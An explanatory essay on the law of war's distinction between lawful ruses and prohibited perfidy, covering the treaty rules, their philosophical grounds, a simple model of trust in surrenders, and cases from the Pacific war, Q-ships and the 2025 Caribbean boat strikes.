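# Ruses of war, perfidy and deception by AI agents

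## What deception does the law of war allow, and what does it forbid?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Much of it comes from treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Additional Protocols of 1977. It rests on a distinction between lawful targets, such as soldiers, tanks and ammunition depots, and people and things with protected status, such as civilians, medics and hospitals, that fighters may not attack.

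A soldier can acquire protected status in the middle of a battle. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international conflicts, a person becomes *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight") by falling into enemy hands, clearly expressing an intention to surrender, or being too badly wounded or sick to put up a defence. The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, publishes the treaty under its formal title, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

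An enemy who sees soldiers clearly surrendering, or a red cross on an ambulance, has to hold fire. Faking a protective signal, meaning any sign or message that claims protected status, can therefore bring a military advantage. The law of war forbids some of these fakes, mainly so that fighters keep trusting the real signals, and allows most other deception. Onishi (2023), in *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, finds strikingly few legal limits on military deception.

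The law on deception in war relies mainly on two terms, ruses of war and perfidy. A ruse of war is a lawful deception, such as camouflage or a decoy, that makes no false claim to legal protection. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the law protects someone, with intent to betray that belief. Both definitions date from wars in which people deceived people, and they depend on words like confidence, belief and intent. Software can now deceive or be deceived. Onishi mentions AI-generated video of events that never happened, and an AI system that researchers tricked into misreading a stop sign.

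### The elements of perfidy

The first paragraph of Article 37 of Additional Protocol I defines perfidy and forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by means of it. An act can therefore fit the definition without breaking the prohibition, and much of the confusion about perfidy comes from treating the two as the same. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, an entry in the online cyber law toolkit of the CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists the conditions for a violation, all of which must be met at once.

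Perfidy requires an act that invites a belief about legal protection. Usually the victim believes that the law obliges him to spare someone, as when a sentry lowers his rifle at the sight of a man in civilian clothes. But the victim may instead believe that the law protects him, as when a platoon accepts an offer of safe surrender and is fired on as it walks out.

Betraying someone's trust is perfidy only if the trust concerns protection under IHL. An officer who falsely gives his word of honour that a bridge is unguarded betrays a different kind of trust. The ICRC's 1972 draft would have covered betrayals of confidence more generally, but according to Onishi, several states found that too vague and insisted on an explicit link to legal protection. The drafters also excluded ordinary bargains between commanders, so it is doubtful whether breaking a local truce can be perfidy, except perhaps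 where the truce serves a duty that IHL already imposes, such as evacuating the wounded. A separate customary rule requires good faith in non-hostile contacts of that sort.

The deceiver must also intend to betray the belief. Under this wording, a soldier who surrenders sincerely and an hour later snatches a guard's weapon has not committed perfidy, though he has lost his protection, because he did not plan a betrayal when he surrendered. The drafting records suggest that the intent must extend to the harm as well, because the drafters wanted to allow soldiers to play dead to survive. Direct proof of intent will be rare, so a court would have to infer it from conduct. Onishi suggests asking whether the method would foreseeably lead a reasonable commander to decide on the basis of legal protection.

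Finally, perfidy is prohibited only if someone is killed, injured or captured as a result. Watts (2014), in *Law-of-War Perfidy*, classifies perfidy by outcome, and Onishi adopts the scheme. "Simple" perfidy has none of these consequences, while "prohibited" perfidy has at least one. "Grave" perfidy causes death or serious injury through the abuse of a recognised protective emblem or sign, and is a grave breach under the Protocol. Onishi adds "benign" perfidy for a soldier who feigns death without meaning to harm anyone. A feigned surrender followed by a shot that misses would count as simple perfidy, which many lawyers find odd. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) argues for punishing the attempt.

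It is unsettled how closely the lie must be linked to the harm. For example, a unit might feign protected status merely to delay an attack. The lie itself hurts nobody, but people die in the battle that follows, perhaps because the delay let the unit prepare. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol refers to a "permanent controversy" on this point. One possible test is the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the deception. Alone, this test is too broad because it includes remote causes, such as the perpetrator's birth, so Onishi would add that the deceiver could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* (2019), a manual on land warfare shared with the Marine Corps, is stricter. It requires a connection in time, with the treachery giving an immediate tactical advantage in the killing or wounding.

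### What counts as a ruse

Article 37 gives four examples of perfidy:

- feigning an intent to negotiate under a flag of truce, or feigning surrender;
- feigning incapacitation by wounds or sickness;
- feigning civilian, non-combatant status;
- feigning protected status with the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the conflict.

The red cross does not appear among them, though the ICRC includes its improper use in the list of examples in its online casebook.

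The article's second paragraph states that ruses are not prohibited and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Military manuals list many more. The ICRC compiled a list from them, which Onishi reproduces. It includes ambushes, feigned retreats, dummy airfields, fake dispatches meant to be intercepted, the use of the enemy's own passwords and words of command, and dressing one unit in the uniforms of several so that the enemy, judging by the soldiers it captures or kills, will overestimate the size of the force.

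Robert Kolb, a scholar of good faith in international law whom Onishi quotes, says that perfidy betrays the enemy about the law, while a ruse betrays him "on a point of fact". This distinction works well in plain cases but less well when one appearance conveys both fact and law. A soldier who walks past a bomb hidden in a parked car has probably ignored the car because it looked harmless, not because he recalled that civilian property may not be attacked, and Onishi sides with those who call this an error of fact. If the same car, with the same disguise, drives towards a checkpoint, the soldiers notice it and have to decide whether to shoot, and their restraint may well come from the law.

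A fighter in civilian clothes may be exploiting his harmless look or his apparent legal status, and nobody can reliably tell which. Article 37 removes the need to decide in the case of people by listing feigned civilian status as perfidy. Onishi calls this a legal fiction. The list has no matching entry for civilian objects, so the law on disguised vehicles and equipment is less certain.

The article also leaves a gap between lawful ruses and prohibited perfidy. A lawful ruse must break no rule of IHL and must not invite confidence in legal protection. A false surrender that harms nobody invites such confidence, so it is not a lawful ruse, but it is not prohibited perfidy either. Onishi treats such acts as a grey area and argues that the general principle of good faith could help a court decide them.

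### Emblems, flags and uniforms

Much of what people loosely call perfidy falls instead under Articles 38 and 39, which prohibit the improper use of emblems and other insignia. Such use is a violation even if no one is killed, injured or deceived.

Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and the other signs and signals that the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol provide for. It also forbids deliberate misuse of other recognised protective signs, including the flag of truce and the emblem for cultural property, and any use of the United Nations emblem without that organisation's permission. The emblems only mark protection that already exists, so a hospital is protected even without a red cross on its roof, and painting one on an arms depot does not give the depot protected status.

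Article 39 of Additional Protocol I bans any use of the flags, insignia or uniforms of neutral states in an armed conflict. It also bans fighters from using the enemy's while attacking, or to "shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". A soldier in enemy uniform deceives a sentry about which side he is on, but does not claim protection under IHL. This is probably why the use of enemy uniforms has its own rule and is not listed among the examples of perfidy.

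States disagree about how far the ban on wearing enemy uniforms extends. The U.S. Army accepts their use outside combat, for instance to gather intelligence or evade capture, though a soldier caught in one behind enemy lines risks being treated as a spy. In the best-known precedent, an American military court acquitted Otto Skorzeny, a German officer whose men had worn American uniforms in the Ardennes in 1944. Commentators cited by the Case Matrix Network, an online resource on international criminal law, warn against using the acquittal as a yardstick. The U.S. Army also allows the use of enemy passwords and codes, on the ground that the ban covers only concrete visual objects and that every army is expected to guard its own codes.

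The rules on flags are looser at sea. By long-standing naval custom, a warship may fly a false flag, even a neutral or enemy one, as long as it lowers that flag before it opens fire. Article 39 does not change the existing rules on espionage or on flags at sea. According to Onishi, the drafters did not want to settle an argument about naval custom, and that argument continues. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), a restatement by experts and not a treaty, forbids a warship to launch an attack under a false flag. It also forbids warships to actively simulate the status of certain vessels at any time, even without attacking, including hospital ships and ships under the protection of the United Nations flag. A commentator quoted by the Case Matrix Network considers the latter prohibition customary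 law.

### Hague law, custom and war crimes

The ban on perfidy is older than the first treaty to use that word. The Lieber Code, which the Union government issued to its armies in 1863 during the American Civil War, condemned deceiving the enemy with flags of protection as an act of bad faith and infamy. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which still apply, forbid "treacherously" killing or wounding members of the hostile nation or army, but permit ruses.

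The Regulations do not define treachery. The idea grew out of chivalry, and lawyers took it to mean any breach of good faith, whether or not the lie concerned legal protection. The 1977 definition covers only deception about legal protection, and Watts argues that states narrowed the ban too far. Whether treachery and perfidy now mean the same thing is disputed. Watts notes that commentators on the law of war have intermittently treated them as synonyms.

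The older wording matters in part because the United States never ratified Additional Protocol I. It is still bound by customary international law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Price (2020) notes that lawyers generally regard the wording of Article 37 as reflecting custom. Two rules in the ICRC's large 2005 study of customary IHL address the distinction between ruses and perfidy. Rule 57, in the chapter *Deception (Rules 57–65)* (published online in 2012), permits ruses as long as they infringe no rule of IHL. Rule 65 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by resort to perfidy, and *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* describes it as applying in both international and civil wars.

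Criminal liability is narrower still. The Rome Statute of 1998, which founded the International Criminal Court, kept the Hague language. It is a war crime to treacherously kill or wound individuals belonging to the hostile nation or army in an international conflict, or "a combatant adversary" in a civil war. Neither crime covers capture. Misusing a flag of truce, the enemy's uniform, the United Nations emblem or the red cross is a separate crime in international conflicts, but only if it causes death or serious injury. Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck can therefore break the law of war without being a crime the Court could try.

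States disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers capture. Additional Protocol I and the ICRC's Rule 65 both include it, but according to the CCDCOE, the United States holds that customary law forbids only killing and wounding by perfidy. A state outside the Protocol that shares the American view could therefore conclude that a kidnapping by men disguised as aid workers did not violate the perfidy rule, provided that nobody was hurt.

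There is less dispute about what the law on destroyed property is than about whether it makes sense. Article 37 covers perfidy used to "kill, injure or capture", so blowing up an empty radar station by feigning surrender falls outside it. The CCDCOE applies the same limit to cyber operations that damage only data or equipment. Critics reply that losing a radar station this way may teach an army to distrust white flags as surely as losing a soldier would. That seems right as a matter of military psychology, but it is an argument for changing the rule, because the current wording leaves little room for a broader reading.

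Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty that covers civil wars, contains no ban on perfidy. *Deception (Rules 57–65)* reports that its drafters had approved a clause on ruses, but that the clause was cut at the last moment, along with other provisions, to simplify the text. The case for a ban on perfidy therefore rests on custom, the Rome Statute and scattered national decisions. In one of these decisions, which the Case Matrix Network cites as authority, the Supreme Court of Nigeria held in 1972 that rebels must not feign civilian status while engaging in military operations. Most of the sources accept that some ban applies, but its extent is less certain. Onishi notes an argument that in civil wars, too, custom bans only perfidy used to kill or injure, while the ICRC's view is that the ban also covers capture.

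### Six cases

A dummy tank is a ruse because it misleads the enemy about the number or position of tanks without feigning legal protection, which tanks don't have. If anything, the decoy draws fire, whereas perfidy works by making the enemy hold fire.

A false radio order is also a ruse, even if the sender uses the enemy's codes and imitates an enemy commander's voice, because the soldiers who obey it and march into an ambush have trusted their own communications, not the law of war. But a message that falsely announces a surrender or identifies a bomber as a medical aircraft is not a ruse on any channel, because it claims legal protection.

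A fake surrender followed by an ambush is the standard case of perfidy. The ambushers raise their hands to make the enemy believe he must spare them, intending from the start to betray that belief, and they are able to shoot him because he follows the rule. If they also wave a white flag, they violate Article 38 too. If every shot misses, they have arguably not violated Article 37, although their conduct is the same.

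Whether a fake surrender used only to escape is lawful depends on the method. A soldier who raises his hands, waits for the enemy to relax and then runs does not commit prohibited perfidy, because he has not killed, injured or captured anyone. The U.S. Army takes the same view of a combatant who feigns death to avoid capture. But a unit that raises a white flag to cover its withdrawal breaks the law, because a flag of truce may not be used merely to gain time for a retreat. The enemy may shoot the fleeing soldier, because under Article 41 an attempt to escape ends his protection from attack.

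Marking an ammunition truck with a red cross is improper use of the emblem from the moment the truck goes into service, even if the enemy never sees it, doesn't believe the marking or loses no one. Proving prohibited perfidy also requires showing an intent to betray the enemy's confidence and linking the deception to a particular death, injury or capture. That is easy if soldiers jump out of the truck and start shooting. If shells from the truck kill someone at the front a week later, the link is probably too remote. The truck remains a lawful target throughout, though an enemy who trusts the emblem will not know this.

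A fighter who dresses as a civilian commits perfidy if he uses the clothes to get close and then kills, wounds or (under Additional Protocol I) captures someone. Article 44 of the Protocol makes an exception for situations, especially in guerrilla wars, in which fighters cannot always distinguish themselves from the population. In those situations, a fighter does not act perfidiously, whatever he is wearing, if he carries his weapon openly during the engagement and while visible to the enemy as he deploys for the attack. According to the U.S. Army, soldiers surprised in their sleep who fight back without their uniforms are not feigning civilian status either. A real civilian who drives a supply truck in the area of operations is also not feigning that status, though the enemy may be entitled to attack him for taking part in the hostilities.

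## Why is this one kind of deception banned?

Lawyers give two main reasons for the ban on perfidy. The ban protects people whom fighters may not attack, and it leaves enemies a way to stop fighting before one of them is destroyed. Price argues that both depend on trust, and considers protecting people more important.

A soldier who spares someone takes a risk. The Ukrainian Red Cross, in *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?*, gives the example of a fighter who pretends to be wounded and kills the person who comes to help. The next person who is really wounded will probably wait longer for help.

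Civilians run a similar risk when fighters dress like them. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* describes the law as a bargain. A soldier who wears a distinctive sign and carries his arms openly makes himself easier to shoot. In exchange, the enemy may not punish him for lawful acts of war if it captures him. Members of armed groups in civil wars have no claim to that immunity, so they have less reason to stand out from the population, and civilians depend more on the ban on perfidy for protection.

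The other reason is that surrenders, truces and ceasefires all require one side to make an offer that the other can believe. If every offer might be a trap, the safest course is to keep shooting.

The drafters of Additional Protocol I had this loss of trust in mind. Onishi cites Ireland's statement that perfidy is a particularly grave military crime because the Geneva Conventions work only as far as combatants are willing to apply them, and that willingness depends on trusting the other side to do the same. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, draw on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Article 37 to argue similarly that killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy betrays "the social order of war" and will undoubtedly reduce respect for the law. "Undoubtedly" is a strong word for a claim about how soldiers behave, given that the historical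 record is more mixed.

### Kant and the Lieber Code

The argument about ending wars is much older than the Protocol. In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed six preliminary articles for a lasting peace between states. The sixth forbids a state at war from permitting hostile acts that would make mutual trust in a future peace impossible. His examples are using assassins and poisoners, breaching the terms of a surrender, and inciting treason in the enemy state.

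Kant reasons that some trust in the enemy's way of thinking must survive even during a war. Without it nobody could make peace, and the fighting would become a war of extermination. Such a war could destroy both sides and all rights with them, leaving perpetual peace only "over the vast graveyard of the human race". He concludes that states must never use the methods that lead to it. He adds that once states have learned to use these methods in war, they keep using them in peacetime. For this reason he counts the sixth article among the strict ones, which allow no delay.

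His list differs from the modern rule. It omits false surrender and condemns the use of spies, which the modern law of war does not prohibit, though a state may punish the spies it catches. But his test is whether a method destroys the trust that a peace would need, and false surrender fits that test better than some of his own examples do. Assassination is one of these, because an army can still trust a white flag after an assassin kills its general.

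The philosopher Arthur Ripstein bases the ban on the need to keep a way out of war. In *Ius In Bello I* (2021), he takes false surrender as the standard case of perfidy and treats it as a wrong specific to war. In *Rules for Wrongdoers* (2021), he argues that perfidy uses the possibility of peace as a weapon and so leaves no way to end the war. This applies whether the deceiver started the war or is defending against it. Ripstein extends the idea to attacks on civilians, which he considers wrong because they make everyone and everything part of the war.

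The Lieber Code (*Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*, 1863) brings the two reasons together in a set of orders for soldiers. Article 16 permits deception but "disclaims acts of perfidy", and the same sentence rules out any act of hostility that makes the return to peace unnecessarily difficult. Under Article 29, the ultimate object of all modern war is a renewed state of peace.

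The protective reason for the ban appears in the articles on flags. Besiegers sometimes asked a town to mark its hospitals, usually with yellow flags, so that they could avoid shelling them. Under Article 117, an enemy's abuse of such flags may be "good cause for refusing to respect" them. Patients in other hospitals would then suffer for somebody else's lie. The Geneva Conventions now try to prevent this by forbidding reprisals against the wounded, medical staff and prisoners, so one false hospital does not entitle an army to shell real ones.

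The Lieber Code also limited how much soldiers had to trust a flag of truce. They did not have to cease fire when one appeared during a battle, and if its bearer was hit, his side had no ground for complaint. But Article 114 called for great caution before convicting a bearer as a spy, because armies needed the flag to remain sacred. Too many false accusations could also have made it useless.

### Honour and trust

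An older argument is that perfidy is dishonourable, whatever its effects. Medieval knights thought so, and according to Watts, their notions of honour permitted endless blood feuds to avenge a knight killed by treachery. The idea survives in the Lieber Code, where men who take up arms against one another remain "moral beings, responsible to one another and to God".

Honour doesn't easily explain why the law bans perfidy but permits ruses. An ambush is hardly a fair fight, yet it is legal. Article 101 of the Lieber Code allows the death penalty for treacherous attempts to injure an enemy on the ground that they are dangerous and hard to guard against, but one could say the same of any good ruse. Price similarly argues that without a further definition of "treachery" in the old ban, the difference between treachery and a ruse would depend on subjective ideas of fairness that no court could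 enforce.

The Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek, whom Watts quotes, had a more exact answer by 1737. He was unusually permissive about war and thought every kind of deceit lawful except perfidy. He reasoned that when one enemy makes a promise to another, the two stop being enemies as far as that promise is concerned. This explains why a soldier may lie about where his guns are but not about whether he has surrendered. It also doesn't require the enemies to admire each other, since two armies that despise each other can still exchange prisoners.

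Still, the argument from trust doesn't explain why perfidy is wrong when it stays secret. Suppose a unit fakes a surrender and kills every witness, so that no one else ever learns of it. Trust in white flags hasn't fallen, yet few people would call the act harmless or permissible. An appeal to honour easily explains why it is wrong. So does Ripstein's Kantian argument, which depends on the principle behind the act and not on whether anyone learns of it. Christopher Kutz, commenting on Ripstein in *Rules for Wrongdoers*, suggests that even Ripstein puts too much weight on the value of a negotiated peace and too little on the breach of trust and lack of honour that make perfidy wrong in itself.

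The argument from trust also has a practical gap. Armies in general do better under the ban, but a lieutenant whose platoon is about to be overrun may care very little whether white flags are trusted next year. A sense of honour can restrain him when his interests do not. Watts worries that the modern rule has lost much of this power to restrain, because states have turned a principle that soldiers understood intuitively into a technical formula better suited to legal advisers and tribunals.

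### A model of the white flag

A small model shows how false surrenders can use up trust. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate.

A soldier sees an enemy raise a white flag. If he accepts and the surrender is real, he gains *b*, because the shooting stops and he has a prisoner. If he accepts and it is false, he loses *c*, which may stand for his life. If he ignores the flag and goes on firing, he gains and loses nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the flag is real. Accepting is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and he accepts only if this is at least zero, which means that

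*p* ≥ *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose *b* is 1 and *c* is 9. To accept a surrender, the soldier needs a chance of at least 0.9 that the flag is real. If the enemy makes 100 real surrenders and 11 false ones, the chance is 100/111, or about 0.901, and he still accepts. One more false surrender lowers it to 100/112, or about 0.893. A soldier who knows these figures and cannot tell the flags apart now refuses all of them, including the 100 real ones.

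In general, soldiers will keep accepting surrenders only if the number of false flags is no more than the number of real ones multiplied by *b*/*c*. If a false surrender becomes twice as dangerous, so that *c* is 18, they will tolerate at most 5 false surrenders alongside the 100 real ones. If only 10 soldiers really surrender, a second false surrender ends acceptance even at the original danger.

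If an army stops accepting surrenders, most of the people harmed will have deceived nobody. With 11 false surrenders, the accepting side gains 100 and loses 99, so it hardly matters to that side whether it keeps taking prisoners. But it matters a great deal to the 100 soldiers who want to surrender, because they may be killed while trying. Those soldiers belong to the same army as the deceivers, so a unit that benefits from staging the twelfth false surrender endangers its own comrades along the rest of the front.

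Camouflage does not do this kind of harm. A soldier who has been shot at from a false bush will look harder at bushes and may fire into a few, but that only wastes ammunition. A man who is surrendering, however, has little to protect him except the enemy's belief that his surrender is real. The same contrast holds in towns. A soldier who poses as a civilian and hides in a crowd teaches the enemy to suspect crowds. Price notes that this is not allowed, although a soldier may blend into a man-made background.

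The model leaves out the duty to accept a real surrender. Suppose that a soldier who shoots someone genuinely surrendering expects a punishment worth *d*. The threshold then falls to *c* / (*b* + *c* + *d*). With *d* at 9, it is about 0.47, and soldiers would go on accepting surrenders through as many as 111 false ones, but they would gain 100 and lose 999. A duty to spare people who surrender can keep soldiers accepting surrenders for a while, but without a ban on false surrenders, the soldiers who obey it bear the losses.

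Real soldiers differ in how much risk they will take and do not know the true rates, so acceptance would usually decline gradually instead of stopping at the twelfth lie. They can also lower *c* by making each surrender safer, for instance by ordering a man to strip before he approaches. They also act on what they have heard, which may be wrong.

### False surrenders in the Pacific war

The war between Japan and the Allies from 1941 to 1945 seems to fit the model well. Allied troops told many stories of Japanese soldiers who came forward to surrender with hidden grenades, or who lay among the dead and attacked the medics. Allied troops often refused quarter, killing men who were trying to surrender. In his history of Japanese prisoners of war, *The Anguish of Surrender* (2003), Ulrich Straus reports that some senior American officers opposed taking prisoners because it exposed their men to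 needless risk, which in the model means they thought *c* was too high.

One of the most influential incidents may not have involved a false surrender. In August 1942, on Guadalcanal, Lieutenant Colonel Frank Goettge of the U.S. Marines took a patrol of about 25 men to look for Japanese troops after a prisoner suggested they were ready to give up and marines reported a white flag in the area. Japanese forces killed all but three of the patrol. Many marines concluded that the enemy had lured Goettge into a trap, but the flag was probably an ordinary Japanese one whose red disc was hidden in its folds. The story spread anyway, and it gave marines who believed it the same reason to distrust surrenders as a real act of perfidy would have.

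Suspicions of this kind can last for decades. The Australian cruiser *Sydney* sank in 1941 after coming unusually close to a disguised German raider, the *Kormoran*, and many Australians believed that only a false surrender, a feigned emergency or some other treachery could explain it. In 2009, an official inquiry devoted some 34 pages to these theories and found no evidence for any of them, according to Henderson and colleagues.

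Historians disagree about how far false surrenders explain why Allied soldiers in the Pacific killed Japanese soldiers who tried to surrender. John Dower's *War Without Mercy* (1986) gives a large role to racial hatred on both sides, and describes a cycle in which each side used the other's atrocities to justify its own. Allied soldiers also knew how Japan treated its prisoners, and some wanted revenge. These motives would have led to killings even if every surrender had been genuine.

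Japanese soldiers had their own reasons not to surrender, including the army's field code of 1941, which told them not to live to suffer the shame of captivity. Real surrenders were therefore rare from the start, so under the model a few false ones, or rumours of them, would be enough to destroy trust. The refusal of quarter made real surrenders rarer still. Niall Ferguson, in a 2004 article on the killing of prisoners, argues that for most soldiers who fought on, the belief that the enemy would kill them even if they surrendered mattered more than discipline or dishonour.

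Some trust did return. Ferguson reports that Allied forces took about one Japanese prisoner for every hundred dead in late 1944, and about one for every seven by mid-1945. Commanders wanted prisoners for intelligence, so they pressed their troops to take them and dropped leaflets urging the Japanese to surrender. According to one wartime intelligence report, it took the promise of ice cream and three days' leave to make American soldiers bring prisoners in alive. Such a reward raises *b*. But by then Japan was also losing the war, and its soldiers were hungrier and more isolated, so the recovery is weak evidence for the model.

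The Pacific war shows that soldiers who fear a trick may stop taking prisoners and that this can reinforce itself, but not that perfidy started the process or that Allied troops would have taken prisoners freely without it.

### Q-ships and the submarine war

At the start of the First World War, a submarine that met an enemy merchant ship was supposed to surface, stop it, and see the crew to safety before sinking it. Complying was also in U-boat commanders' own interest, because they carried few torpedoes and could save them by sinking a stopped ship with gunfire or explosive charges. But surfacing left the submarine slow and easy to hit.

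The Royal Navy took advantage of this with Q-ships, which looked like ordinary merchant vessels but carried hidden guns. When a submarine appeared, part of the crew, known as the "panic party", often rowed away pretending to be terrified, to draw the Germans closer. The gunners still on board then raised the British naval flag and opened fire. In August 1915 the *Baralong* approached *U-27* under an American flag, changed flags, and sank it. The *Baralong*'s crew then shot German survivors, which caused outrage in Germany.

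The disguise and the false flag were lawful ruses under the naval custom of the time. The panic party is harder to defend, at least by later standards. Henderson and colleagues cite the San Remo Manual, which treats an attack as perfidious if the attackers feign distress, for example by having the crew take to life rafts.

The chronology suggests that Q-ships alone did not teach German commanders to torpedo merchant ships without warning. Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in February 1915, months before a Q-ship sank its first submarine. Some commanders still stopped ships after the decoys were known. In the summer of 1916 Lothar von Arnauld de la Perière, a U-boat commander in the Mediterranean, sank 54 ships on a single cruise and used only four torpedoes.

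When Germany adopted unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917, the main argument was economic. The naval staff had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within about five months. Britain was also arming ordinary merchant ships and had told their captains to ram submarines if they could, so surfacing would have been dangerous even without Q-ships. Those who blame British methods for the change and those who blame German strategy are partly disagreeing about how much each of several causes mattered. At most, the record supports the claim that Q-ships gave individual commanders another reason to stay submerged and gave their government another grievance.

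Some British leaders saw an advantage in that. Winston Churchill, who headed the Admiralty until 1915, later wrote that arming merchant ships pushed U-boats to attack from underwater, which made them more likely to sink neutral vessels by mistake and bring other powers into the war against Germany. In the white-flag model, everyone loses when trust collapses, but a government that expects the collapse to hurt its enemy more may be willing to cause it, even if merchant sailors drown as a result.

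### Is the line arbitrary?

Q-ships are a problem for defenders of the present rule, because even a lawful disguise can make an enemy less willing to hold fire. Neutral flags are a bigger problem. British merchant ships sometimes flew them to avoid capture, which custom allowed. In its declaration of February 1915, Germany gave this practice as a reason why neutral ships in the war zone could not count on safety. A ruse that endangers neutral sailors seems to do the kind of harm that supposedly sets perfidy apart.

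Other lawful ruses also reduce trust. An army that receives false orders on its own radio network will begin to doubt real ones, and some of its soldiers may die because they hesitated. If lost trust is the reason for the ban, a critic may ask why the law protects trust in white flags but not trust in radio orders.

The best reply is that an army can restore confidence in its own orders by changing its codes, but a surrendering soldier cannot replace the white flag if the enemy has come to distrust it. He depends on a signal that both sides share, at a moment when he can no longer defend himself. Trust in such signals also benefits both armies, whereas trust in a radio network benefits only the army that uses it, and damaging an enemy's communications is an ordinary aim of war.

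This reply justifies putting the line near legal protection, but it does not justify every detail. The ban does not cover a false surrender in which every shot misses, though it teaches the enemy the same distrust. According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, a U.S. Army teaching text, the ICRC could not win support for an absolute ban at the diplomatic conference. The line has also moved. Article 65 of the Lieber Code classed flying the enemy's national flag to deceive him in battle as perfidy, while modern law treats it as a separate and lesser wrong.

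A rule against every deception that weakens trust would forbid much of what armies do, and few would obey it. Lawyers have instead singled out disguises that put vulnerable people at risk. Henderson and colleagues note that the San Remo Manual bars warships from imitating not only hospital ships but also coastal rescue craft, vessels on humanitarian missions, and passenger ships carrying civilians. Ordinary cargo ships are not on the list, so a warship may still pose as one, as the Q-ships did.

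## How well does the ban hold in practice?

Nobody knows how often fighters break the ban on perfidy. Fighters who break it have reason to hide it, their victims may be dead, and rumours of treachery spread whether or not they are true. The evidence on how far states obey the law of war in general is better, and it gives some idea of when a ban like this one is likely to hold.

### Compliance with the law of war

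The most useful numbers come from *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, by the political scientist James Morrow (2009). He and his assistants studied wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They split each war into pairs of enemies and judged how each side treated the other on nine issues, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War counts as one case. Morrow sorted the cases into four levels of compliance, based on how serious and frequent the violations were. Leaving aside declarations of war, he had evidence on 947 cases. He found full compliance in 41% of them, high compliance in 32% and low compliance in 21%. In the remaining 6%, major violations were so frequent that he classed the side as not complying.

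Compliance depended most on the issue. It was best for chemical and biological weapons, followed by armistices, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded and prisoners of war, and it was worst for civilians. Morrow explains this order by who can break each rule. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. When individuals can break a rule on their own, the enemy cannot easily tell whether a violation was government policy, and may retaliate against a government that was trying to comply.

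Enemies tended to behave alike. In 1,066 comparisons, the two sides were at the same level of compliance in 580 and more than one level apart in only 76. This could be because some wars are more brutal for everyone, but the timing also suggests retaliation. Once one side had broken a rule, the estimated chance that the other would break it within five days was about five in six. Morrow cautions that this does not prove the second violation was a deliberate response.

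Full compliance was about as common where both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty (42%) as where they had not (39%). After adjusting for the issue and other factors, Morrow found that joint ratification was associated with stronger responses to violations and somewhat better compliance. In an earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), he reported that democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to obey it, but that ratification did not change how other states behaved.

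Morrow does not measure perfidy separately. He puts ruses that use a flag of truce under armistices and ruses that use medical signs under the wounded, and treats both as minor violations. An army that broke the rules only in these ways would still score as highly compliant. His list of examples does not mention fighters dressed as civilians. The 41% therefore does not estimate how often armies refrain from perfidy. The ranking by issue does not help much either, because perfidy is split between armistices, which rank second, and the wounded, which rank sixth.

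Morrow's explanation of the ranking is more informative. A false surrender takes only one soldier and a white cloth, so perfidy belongs with the rules that any individual can break. His later book, *Order within Anarchy*, likewise treats perfidy as a source of "noise", his term for violations that make it hard to tell whether the enemy is trying to comply. The book also lists the Goettge patrol as an example of Japanese perfidy, though the incident probably involved no false surrender, which suggests that even a careful count of perfidy would include some cases that never happened.

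Morrow also looked for signs that armies respond to a violation on one issue with violations on another, and found almost none. The Pacific war fits this result poorly too, because Allied troops responded to false surrenders by refusing to take prisoners, and Morrow treats truce flags and prisoners as separate issues. Either the Pacific was unusual or ratings that cover a whole war are too coarse to show the pattern.

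### The boat strike of September 2025

On 2 September 2025, American forces fired on a small boat in the Caribbean with 11 people on board. Nine died at once. The other two clung to the wreckage until a second strike killed them 41 minutes later, according to *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*, a guide from the online law forum Just Security. President Trump announced the attack that day and said the targets belonged to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan criminal group. By September 2026, the civil liberties group ACLU (2026) had counted at least 68 such strikes and 227 deaths. A Pentagon report published in August said the boat strikes had killed no civilians, according to Nick Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026).

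The question of perfidy became public in January 2026, when The New York Times (2026) reported that the U.S. aircraft used in a boat strike looked like a civilian plane and carried its weapons inside the fuselage. *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian aircraft*, in The Washington Post, confirmed this and added that the plane had a crew and fired from a hidden launch tube. Officials who had seen or heard about the surveillance video told the Times that the plane flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it.

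The officials would not say exactly what the plane looked like. In early September, plane-spotters had posted pictures from an airport in the U.S. Virgin Islands of what seemed to be a modified military Boeing 737, white with a blue stripe and no military markings. It may not have been the plane that fired. Zach Vasile, summarising the Times report for the aviation magazine *Flying*, wrote that the attacking plane was the usual military grey but had no markings. The Times article says it was not grey, so Vasile probably made a mistake.

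Sources for both newspapers said the plane's transponder was broadcasting a military identity. That would be evidence against an intent to deceive anyone with a receiver. But the people on the boat probably did not have one, and several lawyers told the Times that the signal therefore did not make the disguise lawful.

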